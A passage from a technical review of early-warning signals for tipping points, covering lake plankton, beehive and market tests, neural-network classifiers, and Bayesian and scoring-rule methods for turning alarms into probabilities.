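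They added that decision theory also requires a list of the situations that could have produced the data. A rising variance might come from a driven transition, a chance transition, or an excursion that will end in recovery. The right response depends on which it is, because a manager facing a driven transition has to reverse the change in conditions, whereas most chance excursions end without intervention.

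Boettiger and Hastings disagreed with Drake about whether the pattern counts as a warning signal for chance transitions. They concluded that no such signal exists and that researchers may never be able to detect these transitions. Their claim is sound if a warning signal has to show that the system has become less stable, but too strong if anything that raises the probability of a collapse counts, since the displacement does that. Drake's proposal is correct in principle under the second definition, but in these models it amounts to monitoring how far the population has fallen.

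### When the noise itself changes

In all of these calculations the noise has constant strength. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016), the study of market crashes, also simulated chance transitions with growing noise. Its simplest model is

du = (−h + ru − u³) dt + σ dW,

where u stands for a stock index and W is Brownian motion. With r = 3 and h = 0 there are two stable states, at about 1.7 and −1.7, and the model is far from a bifurcation.

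With strong but constant noise, the signals did not rise consistently before a jump. The result was the same in 5,000 runs of a more detailed market model, in which some traders buy and sell according to a stock's underlying value and others follow the crowd. This differs from the skew that Boettiger and Hastings found, probably because of the records, which covered 1,000 observations before each crash in the detailed model. If the fall took up only a small part of such a record, it would have little effect on tau.

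When the researchers gradually increased σ, the variance rose before the jump but the autocorrelation did not, as the linear model predicts. The rising variance reflected a real increase in risk. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation that Ritchie and Sieber also use, gives the average rate of jumps. In this model, doubling σ² from 0.5 to 1 cuts the average wait for a jump from about 12,000 time units to about 130, while the pull towards each stable state stays the same. A researcher who tracks the noise could therefore see the risk growing long before the final excursion begins.

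The market data fit this picture better than they fit constant noise. In 115 years of the Dow Jones index, the variance rose very strongly (tau above 0.9) in 16 periods, and the study linked nine of them to a later major or minor crisis. Nine in 16 is far better than one in 59, but the comparison overstates how well the signal works. The interval between signal and crisis ranged from three months to five years, and it is easier to find a matching crisis when there is no fixed time limit. According to the study, the signal doesn't predict when a crash will come, and using it for policy would require weighing the costs and benefits.

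Changing conditions can also make the timing of a chance transition more predictable. Ritchie and Sieber studied a system whose conditions change quickly, but not quite quickly enough to tip it without noise. Noise is unlikely to tip the system before or after the change, and is most likely to do so around the time when conditions change fastest. *Precursors to Rare Events in Stochastic Resonance* (2019) considers systems driven by a regular outside cycle, such as the seasons, and proposes a new indicator for their jumps between stable states. It also notes that few results identify reliable indicators for transitions caused by noise.

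With very strong noise, a system may jump back and forth between its states well before it reaches a bifurcation. *Flickering as an early warning signal* argues that slowing down is then irrelevant and that signals based on it should be expected to fail. A manager can still learn from the jumps that a second state exists and that ordinary disturbances are enough to reach it. A manager could not learn this from a rising tau before a single excursion.

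## 2013 to 2026: tests that include systems that did not collapse

Boettiger, Hastings and Drake based their debate on simulated populations, where it is easy to count how often a signal rises without a collapse. In 2013 hardly anyone had made that count for real systems, except in a few experiments with untreated controls. The count requires records of systems that did not tip and a way to identify tipping without using the signal itself. Long-running monitoring programmes can supply such records because they continue whether or not a lake collapses.

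### Turning points in 126 populations

*Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) analysed 126 records of 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the north-western North Sea. The records are 25 to 264 years long. The researchers chose them for their length and variety, not because they ended in a collapse. Only the North Sea had a documented regime shift, an abrupt and lasting change in an ecosystem, whatever its cause.

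The event they tried to predict was much broader than tipping. They fitted a smooth curve to each record, classed its slope at every point as rising, falling or level, and looked for turning points, where the long-term trend changed. They had a theoretical reason for casting the net so wide. In 2013 Sonia Kéfi and colleagues had shown with models that variance and autocorrelation can also rise before smooth, reversible transitions. Burthe and colleagues then matched the turning points with significant rises in each signal:

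| Outcome | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and turning point | 16 (9%) | 19 (13%) |
| Turning point, no signal | about 65 (38%) | about 61 (40%) |
| Signal, no turning point | about 90 (53%) | about 71 (47%) |
| All three outcomes | 170 | 152 |

The percentages are shares of these three outcomes taken together, so 53 percent is not a false-positive rate. That rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all occasions with no turning point ahead, including those when the signal gave no alarm. The study doesn't count the occasions without an alarm, and their number could change whether the signal beats chance. With 100 of them, the false-positive rate for variance would be 90/190, or 47 percent, and the signal would be much worse than chance. With 900, the rate would be 9 percent and the signal would be better than chance.

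The table implies that variance detected about 20 percent of the turning points and autocorrelation about 24 percent. About 15 percent of the variance alarms and 21 percent of the autocorrelation alarms corresponded to a turning point. Someone who acted on every alarm in these populations would usually have acted when there was no turning point, and would still have missed most of the turning points that occurred. The two signals gave different classifications for 43 percent of the records.

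These figures are weaker evidence against the theory of critical slowing down than they may appear. A seabird colony that stops growing because it has filled its cliff has a turning point, but it has not necessarily become less stable. Burthe and colleagues also interpolated 85 of the records to evenly spaced time steps, which adds artificial autocorrelation.

### Five lakes and artificial records

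A fairer test of the theory would use shifts that ecologists have independent reasons to regard as critical transitions. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose five well-studied lakes on that basis in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*. In Lake Washington, for example, smelt ate the small shrimps that had been eating water fleas, so the water fleas multiplied, grazed down the algae and cleared the water.

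Gsell and colleagues took 14 variables from these lakes, such as algal biomass and water clarity, and used three statistical methods to find the abrupt steps in each. This gave them 16 records, each ending at a step. For each record they computed trends in four indicators: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are) and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

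At least one of the four indicators moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 records. If each indicator were equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the others, this would be expected in 15 records. Of the 64 individual trends, 36 (56 percent) went in the expected direction. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, compared with about 5.6 expected if the two were independent.

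All five lakes had shifted, so the study could not measure how often the indicators rise in stable lakes. Gsell and colleagues instead compared the trends with surrogate series, artificial stable records like those in the 2008 climate study. Only three of the 64 trends differed significantly from the surrogates in more than half of the comparisons, and 32 did not differ significantly in any.

Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, reviews what surrogate time series can establish. Analysts can generate surrogates in several ways, as Dakos and colleagues did, and each method assumes a particular stationary process as the null hypothesis. If the trend in the real record is stronger than the trends in the surrogates, the record probably did not come from that process. Lehnertz warns that this is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a critical transition,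 because many other departures from the stationary process would give the same result.

*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that random noise whose strength slowly grows can produce a Kendall's tau close to 1 with no bifurcation ahead. A lake in an increasingly stormy region would likewise have a higher tau than its surrogates, but comparing it with a neighbouring control lake, like Paul Lake in the 2011 experiment, would reveal the false alarm. Surrogates mainly protect against trends that overlapping windows create from random fluctuations. They also don't account for the unlucky run of disturbances before a chance collapse.

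Masuda's own method tries to distinguish growing noise from an approaching bifurcation by the shape of the rise in variance. Near a fold, the variance rises more and more steeply. The method raises an alarm only when such a curve fits clearly better than a straight line at three successive steps. It detected the fold in all 100 runs of a simulated system with two stable states and gave few false positives in other simulations. But Masuda took 100 measurements at each of up to 50 levels of the changing condition, and few lakes have comparable data. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate might still cause a false alarm.

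Lehnertz also describes a different use of surrogates, in which the alarms are artificial. The analyst places as many alarms as the method raised at random times in the record, then checks whether the real alarms were better timed. This test suits systems that tip repeatedly, such as the brain of a person with epilepsy, but a lake that has shifted only once provides almost no data for the comparison.

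### Sorting the lakes before looking at the signals

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from nine lakes in North America, Europe, Israel and Japan. Of these records, 44 preceded a critical transition, and the 242 that did not served as controls.

They made this division without using the warning signals, from the yearly totals of plant plankton and animal plankton in each lake. To count as a critical transition, a change had to pass three tests:

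- The total changed abruptly at some point in time.
- It also changed abruptly when plotted against environmental conditions, which they summarised in one number from water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus.
- Its values clustered around two levels instead of one.

A chance transition should fail the second test, because it happens while conditions stay the same. Boettiger and Hastings had asked for a reason other than the rising signal to think that changing conditions drove a collapse, and the procedure therefore provides one.

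Only four groups of plankton met the criteria for a critical transition: the animal plankton of Lakes Kasumigaura and Monona, and the plant plankton of Lakes Kinneret and Washington. Several shifts that ecologists had accepted as real were not critical transitions. The small number also limits the test, because the 44 records describe different organisms in only these four groups, and organisms in one lake share the same weather and the same shift.

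The most successful method combined the records of several organisms and raised an alarm when an indicator rose unusually far above its own past average. Its probability of classifying a record correctly was 59 percent for monthly data (95 percent credible interval 38 to 77 percent) and 71 percent for yearly data (47 to 87 percent). Both intervals include 50 percent. The classic method, which applies a moving window to one organism at a time, reached only 29 percent on yearly data.

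Overall accuracy can mislead when most systems are stable. A method that never raised an alarm would classify 242 of the 286 records correctly, or 85 percent. Comparing the detection rate with the false-positive rate is more useful. The indicator that did best across all the conditions, which also pools several organisms, had a detection rate of 62 percent and a false-positive rate of 51 percent on monthly data, and 70 and 48 percent on yearly data. This is some evidence of skill, but it is weak because it comes from only four transitions. The estimate is also optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose the data treatment that worked best on the lakes that tipped.

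### Classifiers trained on simulated collapses

Simulations can provide any number of collapses and non-collapses, so researchers can use them to train a classifier to tell the two apart. Thomas Bury and colleagues published a classifier of this kind in 2021, and Smita Deb and colleagues published EWSNet, which O'Brien and colleagues tested, in 2022. EWSNet is a neural network trained on records from mathematical models. Given a new record, it estimates the probabilities of a critical transition, a smooth transition and no transition. It can use any pattern that helped it sort the training records, so it doesn't have to rely on variance or autocorrelation.

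O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions of EWSNet. One had learned from the simulated records as they were, and the other from records rescaled to run from 1 to 2. Counting an alarm whenever a critical transition was the most probable outcome, they found these rates:

| Version and data | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale, monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Original scale, yearly | 88% | 94% |
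| Rescaled, monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Rescaled, yearly | 8% | 3% |

In the first two rows the classifier raises an alarm for nearly every lake, and in the last two for hardly any. Changing the units of measurement affected its output far more than whether the lake was about to tip. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the first version could be useful where missing a transition does more harm than intervening needlessly. But treating every lake as endangered would catch all the transitions without a classifier.

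Three of EWSNet's developers took part in the lake study, including Deb, its second author, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain its poor score. O'Brien and colleagues note that EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it on simulations that resemble the target system, which the lake study purposely did not do. Such tuning requires a good model of the lake, and O'Brien's team asks whether anyone who has one would still need the classifier.

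The approach depends on both the stable and the collapsing training records resembling real ones. If the simulated stable systems all have steady, simple noise, the classifier can't learn that a stormy decade is harmless. It also can't learn to tell a chance collapse from a driven one unless the training set contains both and labels them differently. A trained classifier assumes a whole population of systems, in proportions its developers chose, whereas a surrogate test assumes one kind of stability for one record.

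### Ten beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest controls of these tests. It uses measurements from a 2018 experiment with ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five colonies in one apiary received no treatment against *Varroa destructor*, a parasitic mite. The other five, four kilometres away in the same weather, received repeated treatments that kept the mites rare. All the treated colonies survived. Four of the five infested colonies died out, and the fifth, CR/12, survived the winter.

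As in the *Daphnia* and Peter Lake experiments, nobody selected the colonies by their outcome. But each apiary had only one kind of colony, so any local difference between the two sites would look like an effect of the mites.

A sensor in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep the inside of a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, so a drifting temperature may indicate a weakening colony. Proverbio and colleagues removed the slow trend, computed each indicator over all the data available up to a given day, and measured its rise with Kendall's tau. This imitates a beekeeper who cannot see the future. They then computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), once with daily averages and once with the full data:

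| Signal | AUC, daily averages | AUC, every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A signal with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. Both warning signals rose in many of the infested hives, but they also rose in the healthy hives. A study of only the infested hives could have reported the rises as a success. The lowest daily minimum temperature, which Colin and colleagues had proposed as a warning in 2025, had an AUC of 0.48.

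With ten colonies, however, even a very good signal would be hard to recognise. If the colonies are ranked by a signal that is unrelated to survival, all 252 ways of dividing the ranks into two groups of five are equally likely. Eight of them (3.2 percent) give an AUC of at least 0.92 or at most 0.08. Including the next possible values, 0.88 and 0.12, adds six more and raises the total to 5.6 percent. At the usual 5 percent level, an AUC must therefore be at least 0.92 or at most 0.08 to be distinguished from chance. Counting CR/12 as a survivor, which makes the groups four and six, gives nearly the same limits.

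All six values in the table lie well inside that range. The calculation doesn't fit them exactly, because Proverbio and colleagues counted signals repeatedly over time within each hive, but repeated readings of one hive don't increase the number of colonies. If the true AUC is 0.66, a result of that size would need about 25 colonies in each group to be distinguishable from chance. If taus are roughly normally distributed, a good signal with a true AUC of 0.8 would reach 0.92 in well under half of experiments this small.

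So the study did not demonstrate that the warning signals have skill, though they may still have some. Proverbio and colleagues urge caution because the number of colonies is small, and they treat the AUC values as descriptive. Their statement that simple mean temperature outperforms the warning signals needs the same caution, since ten colonies are too few to distinguish an AUC of 0.66 from one of 0.53.

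The alarm dates are more informative than the AUC values. For mean temperature, Proverbio and colleagues chose the tau threshold that gave the best balance on the ROC curve, and raised an alarm when tau stayed above it for at least five days. With daily data, this produced alarms in all five treated hives, all of which survived, but not in two of the hives that died, including the first to collapse. With the 20-minute data, all ten hives triggered an alarm. The season is a plausible cause, because every colony cools as winter approaches.

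Proverbio and colleagues also tested whether the signals could have worked. In three published models of a bee colony, a rising death rate among foraging bees shrinks the colony steadily until it reaches zero at a critical rate. This is a transcritical bifurcation, so the theory predicts slowing down. When they simulated one of the models, a year of data gave no lasting significant signal, however often they sampled it. The signals became significant only after about 1,600 days. The hive sensors had run for at most four months, so, based on these simulations, the signals had little chance of appearing.

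### Whether these were the wrong systems to test

Defenders of the theory can reply that most of these failures don't count against it. The theory predicts slowing down before driven transitions, and Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, explain that the mathematics behind the signals no longer holds when noise or a fast change in conditions tips the system. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that how useful the signals are depends on how each ecosystem tips. They find the strongest evidence in shallow lakes that slowly fill with nutrients, and weak, inconsistent signals in coral reefs, which mostly tip through sudden shocks. Litzow and Hunsicker (2016) had already set out to find which real ecosystems fit the theory, in *Early warning signals, nonlinearity, and signs of hysteresis in real ecosystems*.

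This reply is strong for the 126 populations, where many of the turning points may not have been critical transitions. It is weaker for the five lakes, which Gsell and colleagues chose because the ecology suggested alternative stable states, though they concede that this does not prove the shifts were critical transitions. It is weakest for the plankton study, because O'Brien and colleagues first identified which transitions qualified as critical, and the signals still did little better before those.

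They say the sorting was a best guess. A lake that responds steeply but reversibly to nutrients looks the same as one that has passed through a fold, unless conditions have since eased enough to show whether it returns to its earlier state. Not every organism in a lake has to show critical slowing down when the lake as a whole loses stability. A defender of early-warning signals could therefore still argue that the 44 records contained the wrong lakes or the wrong organisms. But if researchers can't identify the right cases after the event with the best available sorting, a manager is unlikely to identify them beforehand.

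Sparse data are another possible explanation. Gsell told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that the lake study relied on measurements taken weekly or every two weeks, which makes robust signals hard to find. In the linear model, if the time plankton take to recover from a disturbance doubles from five days to ten as the lake loses stability, the autocorrelation rises from 0.25 to 0.50 in weekly samples but only from 0.002 to 0.05 in monthly samples. A window of 100 observations has a sampling error of about 0.1, so the monthly change would be invisible.

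Sparse sampling is a weaker explanation for the poor performance of variance. The formula σ²/(2α) doesn't contain the time between observations, so the variance doubles in this example whether the lake is sampled weekly or monthly. A hundred independent observations are enough to estimate a variance to within about 14 percent. If sparse sampling were the whole problem, variance should have done clearly better than autocorrelation in monthly data, but it did not stand out in any of these studies. Gsell and colleagues also found no significant relationship between an indicator's behaviour and the length of the record or the sampling interval, although 16 records are too few to rule one out.

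Variance can also fail for a reason unrelated to the amount of data. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves, 2023) allows the noise strength to depend on the system's state. The variance is then h²/(2k), where h is the noise strength at the stable state and k is the recovery rate, called α in the linear model.

In the simplest equation for a population shrinking towards a transcritical bifurcation, as in the bee models, the stable population size and the recovery rate both equal p, the remaining distance to the bifurcation. With constant noise (h = 1), the variance is 1/(2p) and grows without limit as p approaches zero, as the theory of slowing down predicts. If the noise is proportional to population size (h = p), the variance is p²/(2p), or p/2, and falls to zero. The autocorrelation rises in both cases.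 A declining population can therefore lose stability while its variance falls, and whether variance should rise depends on how the noise scales with population size, which ecologists seldom know.

If these replies are right, the signals still appear before driven transitions when measurements are frequent, the noise is suitable and the right variable is measured. The laboratory experiments with yeast and cyanobacteria support that conditional claim, and the lake and beehive data don't refute it. But the signals had attracted so much interest because they were expected to work without detailed knowledge of the system. They are no longer a generic warning if a manager has to establish the type of transition, the type of noise and the right species before trusting a rising variance.

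Marten Scheffer, the lead author of the 2009 *Nature* review, accepted part of this. According to *Resource*, he held that a shift can never be predicted, because chance plays a part, but that one can measure whether a system is losing or gaining vitality. His group therefore now called the signals "indicators of resilience" instead of early warning signals.

The new name changes what counts as an error. If variance rises in a lake that never tips, the lake may really have become less resilient and avoided tipping by chance. That is reasonable, but it means a lake's survival can no longer show that the indicator was wrong. Testing the new claim requires a separate measurement of resilience, such as how long the lake takes to recover from a known disturbance. Proverbio and colleagues considered this interpretation for the bees and decided against it. Every colony becomes more fragile towards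 winter, so an indicator that detects fragility in all ten would give a beekeeper very little information.

### Which results reach the journals

Choosing records that ended in a collapse is one form of selection, and publication may add another. If researchers publish rising signals but not flat ones, the literature will overstate the detection rate even if every published analysis is sound. Unpublished tests leave no public record, so the size of this effect is hard to measure. Literature reviews can't correct for it because they rely on reported results, as did the 2024 survey of climate, ecological and human systems led by Dakos.

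O'Brien and colleagues compared 21 indicators and 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasons, which together allow 336 analyses of the same monthly plankton data. If each analysis had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 17 would find a signal in a stable lake. A researcher who tried a few and reported the one that worked could publish a lucky success without being dishonest. Lehnertz notes that quite a few studies report only sensitivity, which an analyst can tune to 100 percent on known transitions by ignoring false alarms.

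On the other hand, journals have published studies in which the signals failed. The lake studies appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and *Nature Communications*, and people who had helped to develop the methods co-wrote them. In 2026 Drake, who had defended the use of the signals in 2013, reported with Pejman Rohani that they had found no evidence of slowing down before measles outbreaks in the United States. Negative results may even have become easier to publish once doubt about the signals became a research topic.

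Researchers could limit both kinds of selection by fixing the systems, the definition of a collapse, the indicator and the alarm threshold before they know any outcome. In the beehive experiment, the colonies were chosen before their outcomes were known, but the alarm threshold was derived afterwards from the same ten hives on which Proverbio and colleagues then tested it. Even with that advantage, the threshold did not separate the healthy hives from the dying ones.

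## Turning a warning into a probability

The tests on lakes and beehives measured how often a warning signal appears with and without a collapse, but a manager needs the probability that a lake showing the signal is about to tip. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) argued that climate researchers easily confuse the two, and proposed using Bayes' theorem to calculate the second from the first.

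Their analogy is a car alarm, which passing trucks and thunder set off more often than burglars do.

### From an alarm to a probability

Write T for "a tipping point is approaching" and S for the signal. Rietkerk and colleagues use Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

P(T | S) / P(not T | S) = [P(S | T) / P(S | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)].

The last fraction is the prior odds, which express how likely tipping seemed before anyone looked at the signal. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is when a tipping point is approaching than when none is. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x).

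For an alarm that either goes off or doesn't, the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Suppose that 10 percent of systems are approaching a transition, and that the alarm goes off in 25 percent of those and in 5 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 5 and the prior odds are 1/9, so the posterior odds are 5/9 and the probability is 5/14, or about 36 percent. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are approaching a transition. The alarm goes off in 25 of those and in 45 of the other 900, so 25 of the 70 alarms are correct.

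If the detection rate is 61 percent, 61 of 106 alarms are correct, or about 58 percent. But if only 1 percent of systems are approaching a transition, false alarms rise to 49.5 per 1,000 systems, and correct alarms fall to 2.5 with the lower detection rate or 6.1 with the higher one. About 5 percent of alarms are then correct with the lower rate and 11 percent with the higher one.

In Boettiger and Hastings's May 2012 study, rising variance had a detection rate of 25 percent and the likelihood test had a rate of 61 percent. Both rates come from one simulated population, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about real lakes. For comparison, the table includes the best all-round indicator from the plankton study of nine lakes, which had a detection rate of 62 percent and a false-positive rate of 51 percent on monthly data.

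| Probability before the alarm | After it: variance, simulated population | After it: likelihood test, simulated population | After it: plankton indicator, real lakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 21% | 39% | 6% |
| 10% | 36% | 58% | 12% |
| 33% | 71% | 86% | 38% |

The plankton indicator detects as many transitions as the likelihood test, but an alarm from it hardly changes the probability.

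Bayes' theorem corrects the confusion between the two probabilities, but its result will still be too high if selection on the outcome has inflated the detection rate. In the earlier example, counting chance collapses as driven ones raised the reported detection rate from 50 to 65 percent. With a 10 percent base rate and 5 percent false positives, this would make the alarm seem right 59 percent of the time instead of 53.

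### Other explanations for the signal

The usual significance test compares a trend with random fluctuations in a stable record, so its 5 percent false-positive rate covers only that one explanation. Rietkerk and colleagues argue that P(S | not T) should cover every plausible explanation other than tipping, including chaotic dynamics, changes in how a sediment or ice core records the climate, and smooth transitions without a tipping point.

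They demonstrated the last of these with a simple model of the Atlantic circulation:

dx = [μ − x(1 + η²(1 − x)²)] dt + σ dW.

Here x is a difference in salinity between two parts of the ocean, μ is the inflow of fresh water, and η² sets the strength of a feedback between salinity and the circulation. The model has a fold only if η² is greater than 3. Rietkerk and colleagues slowly increased μ, once with η² at 7.5, which leads to a fold, and once with η² at 2, which doesn't. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly both times.

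The reason is the same as for the cubic model of the Atlantic, in which the pull back to the stable state weakens without reaching zero. When η² = 2, the strength of the pull is 3 − 8x + 6x². It falls from 3 at x = 0 to one third at x = 2/3, so recovery becomes nine times slower.

Smooth transitions can greatly reduce the probability that an alarm signals a fold. Suppose that 10 percent of systems are approaching a fold, 20 percent are approaching a smooth transition and 70 percent are stable. If the alarm goes off in 61 percent of systems approaching either kind of change and 5 percent of stable systems, 1,000 systems will produce 61 + 122 + 35 = 218 alarms. Of these, 28 percent come from systems approaching a fold. A researcher who assumed that all the systems not approaching a fold were stable would have calculated 58 percent.

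Outside events can also cause false alarms. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a 150-year period that included the Samalas eruption of 1257 in a climate model's simulation of the past millennium. Testing each location separately at the 5 percent level, they found significant rises in autocorrelation over 20 percent of the Earth's surface and in variance over 24 percent. If we take 24 percent as the false-positive rate, with a detection rate of 61 percent and a base rate of 10 percent, an alarm would be right 22 percent of the time. This is a bad case because they chose the period for its unusually widespread false signals.

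### A worked example for the Atlantic

Rietkerk and colleagues then did the whole calculation with the same ocean model. They supposed a researcher had found a Kendall's tau of 0.3 for the autocorrelation, a trend that would be significant at the 5 percent level in their example. Someone making the prosecutor's mistake would conclude that the circulation was more than 95 percent likely to be approaching a tipping point.

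The likelihood ratio comes from simulations of 1,000 records heading for a tipping point and 1,000 heading for a smooth transition, with tau computed for each. The probability density at a tau of 0.3 was 0.53 for the first group and 2.77 for the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.53/2.77, or 0.191, so a tau of 0.3 is about five times as likely before a smooth transition as before a tipping point.

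They supposed that experts consider a tipping point half as likely as no tipping point, which gives prior odds of 0.5. The posterior odds are 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.0955, so the probability of tipping is 0.0955/1.0955, or 0.087. The statistically significant warning signal lowers this probability from 33 percent to about 9 percent.

This result applies to a tau of exactly 0.3. An alarm that went off at any tau of 0.3 or more would also count higher values, so its likelihood ratio would be different and could be above 1. Rietkerk and colleagues chose the 0.3 and the model's settings arbitrarily, and they warn against drawing any conclusion about the real Atlantic.

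The paper's methods section misdescribes two numbers. It calls the ratio of 0.191 moderate evidence for the tipping model, but a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. It also calculates 0.53/(0.53 + 2.77) = 0.16 and calls this the probability of the signal given an approaching tipping point. This is the probability of an approaching tipping point given the signal, if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. The paper warns against this same confusion. Neither error affects the final figure of 0.087.

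### A prior for an event nobody has observed

Nobody has watched the Atlantic circulation collapse, so there is no observed frequency to use as a prior. The lack of a collapse so far is weak evidence of safety. If the risk were the same every year, 150 years without a collapse would rule out only annual risks above about 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An annual risk of 2 percent gives a 64 percent chance of collapse over 50 years. The risk also changes as the climate warms.

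Rietkerk and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from climate models, ancient climate records and expert judgement, but all three have problems. In a systematic search of complex climate models, only a minority showed an abrupt shift in any given part of the climate, mostly under the highest emissions. That would suggest a low prior, but Boers, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements*, cite several studies indicating that such models make some parts of the climate too stable. Ancient records contain abrupt shifts, but many happened in an ice-age climate very different from today's. Experts may already have taken published warning signals into account, so combining their estimates with those signals could count the same evidence twice.

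Researchers can also simulate rare events directly. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Castellana and colleagues used a simple ocean model to estimate a 15 percent probability of a partial collapse of the Atlantic circulation within 100 years. But those simulated collapses were chance transitions, caused by random variation in fresh water. Rietkerk and colleagues leave chance transitions out of T because the theory predicts no warning signal for them. Estimating the probability of a collapse from any cause therefore requires adding them separately.

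Knowing how a system works may show that it can tip, but not how likely it is to tip. Proverbio and colleagues, for example, analysed a diagram of the influences on a single bee's health, such as parasites and toxic chemicals. All the feedback loops between different influences were self-reinforcing, which makes two stable states possible. The diagram doesn't show how often a bee passes from one state to the other.

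Rietkerk and colleagues admit that the prior will often be very uncertain, but reply that their method at least makes the uncertainty visible. Researchers can also sensibly publish the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors, but two readers who accept the same signal could still disagree widely about the risk. For the likelihood test in the table above, raising the prior from 1 to 33 percent raises the resulting probability from 11 to 86 percent.

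### Forecasts with a deadline

Du Plessis and colleagues want researchers to forecast whether a system will tip within a fixed time, called the horizon. The prior then depends on the horizon. If a system has a 10 percent chance of tipping over a century and the risk is constant, its chance of tipping in any one decade is about 1 percent. The two base rates in the first calculation could therefore describe the same system over different periods.

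One way to make such a forecast comes from Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate, α², falls in a straight line if conditions change steadily. The forecaster fits a line to recent estimates of α² and extends it to the horizon Δ:

C = β₀ + β₁Δ,

where β₀ is the present value and β₁ is the slope. The alarm goes off if C is below a chosen threshold. If α² is now 0.5 and falls by 0.02 a year, C is 0.1 for a horizon of 20 years and −0.1 for 30 years. With a threshold of zero, only the 30-year forecast raises an alarm.

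Ashwin and colleagues tested this on simulated systems in which conditions either stopped short of a fold or went past it. From 1,000 simulations they took the first 100 that tipped and the first 100 that didn't. The forecasts worked well when conditions moved steadily in one direction, but extrapolation could fail when conditions reversed or when the system was too far from the fold for the straight-line rule to hold.

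Du Plessis and colleagues also require both kinds of run in a test set, citing the prosecutor's fallacy. Because real climate tipping is rare, most of these runs have to come from models. A test set divided equally between the two kinds is convenient for measuring detection and false-positive rates, but it overstates how often an alarm would be right where transitions are rare. With a detection rate of 61 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, 92 percent of the alarms in such a set would be right, compared with 11 percent where only one system in 100 is approaching a transition.

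### Measuring skill

Du Plessis and colleagues recommend comparing warning systems by their informedness, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect signal scores 1, and a signal no better than chance scores 0. A method that never raises an alarm also scores 0, however many stable systems it classifies correctly. On the simulated population, the variance scores 0.20 and the likelihood test scores 0.56. The plankton indicator scores 0.11.

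Informedness does not account for the base rate. An alarm with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 39 percent also has an informedness of 0.56. At a base rate of 1 percent, only about 2 percent of its warnings would be correct, compared with 11 percent for the likelihood test.

Du Plessis and colleagues also write that the AUC is sensitive to the proportions of tipping and non-tipping examples, which is incorrect if taken literally. Each of the two rates on the ROC curve is calculated from only one group, so adding more stable systems of the same kind doesn't move the curve. In the earlier example with three approaching and three stable systems, the approaching system scored higher in seven of nine pairs. With ten copies of each stable system, it would score higher in 70 of 90 pairs, and the AUC would still be 0.78. Informedness uses the same two rates, and Du Plessis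 and colleagues correctly call it independent of the proportions.

Their warning is still useful in practice because an AUC estimated from only a few tipping examples is imprecise, and even when the AUC is high, most alarms can still be wrong if tipping is rare.

They also recommend issuing probabilities instead of simple alarms and judging them with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the system tipped within the horizon and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

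These are the expected scores for three ways of using the two simulated signals, with a 10 percent base rate and 5 percent false positives:

| Forecast | 25% detection rate | 61% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10%, ignoring the signal | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% after an alarm, otherwise 0% | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| The probability from Bayes' theorem | 0.085 | 0.063 |

Treating every alarm as a certainty scores worse than ignoring the weaker signal, and only slightly better than ignoring the stronger one. The score also shows that accurate probabilities aren't enough, since a forecaster who always answers 10 percent will be right about the overall frequency but can't tell anyone which systems are in danger.

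### How far Boers and colleagues accept the criticism

Boers and colleagues present evidence that four parts of the climate have become less stable in recent decades: the Greenland Ice Sheet, the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon. They cite Boettiger and Hastings and agree that studying only records with abrupt shifts can produce false positives and too much confidence in the signals. Their answer is to look for warning signals only where there are strong, independent reasons to expect a system could tip, such as a known self-reinforcing feedback.

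In Bayesian terms, this raises the prior, which is the share of systems approaching a transition. If that share rose from 1 to 10 percent, an alarm from the likelihood test would be right 58 percent of the time instead of 11. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that systems able to tip are also likely to be approaching their thresholds. A rainforest, for example, may have a second stable state and still be centuries away from reaching it.

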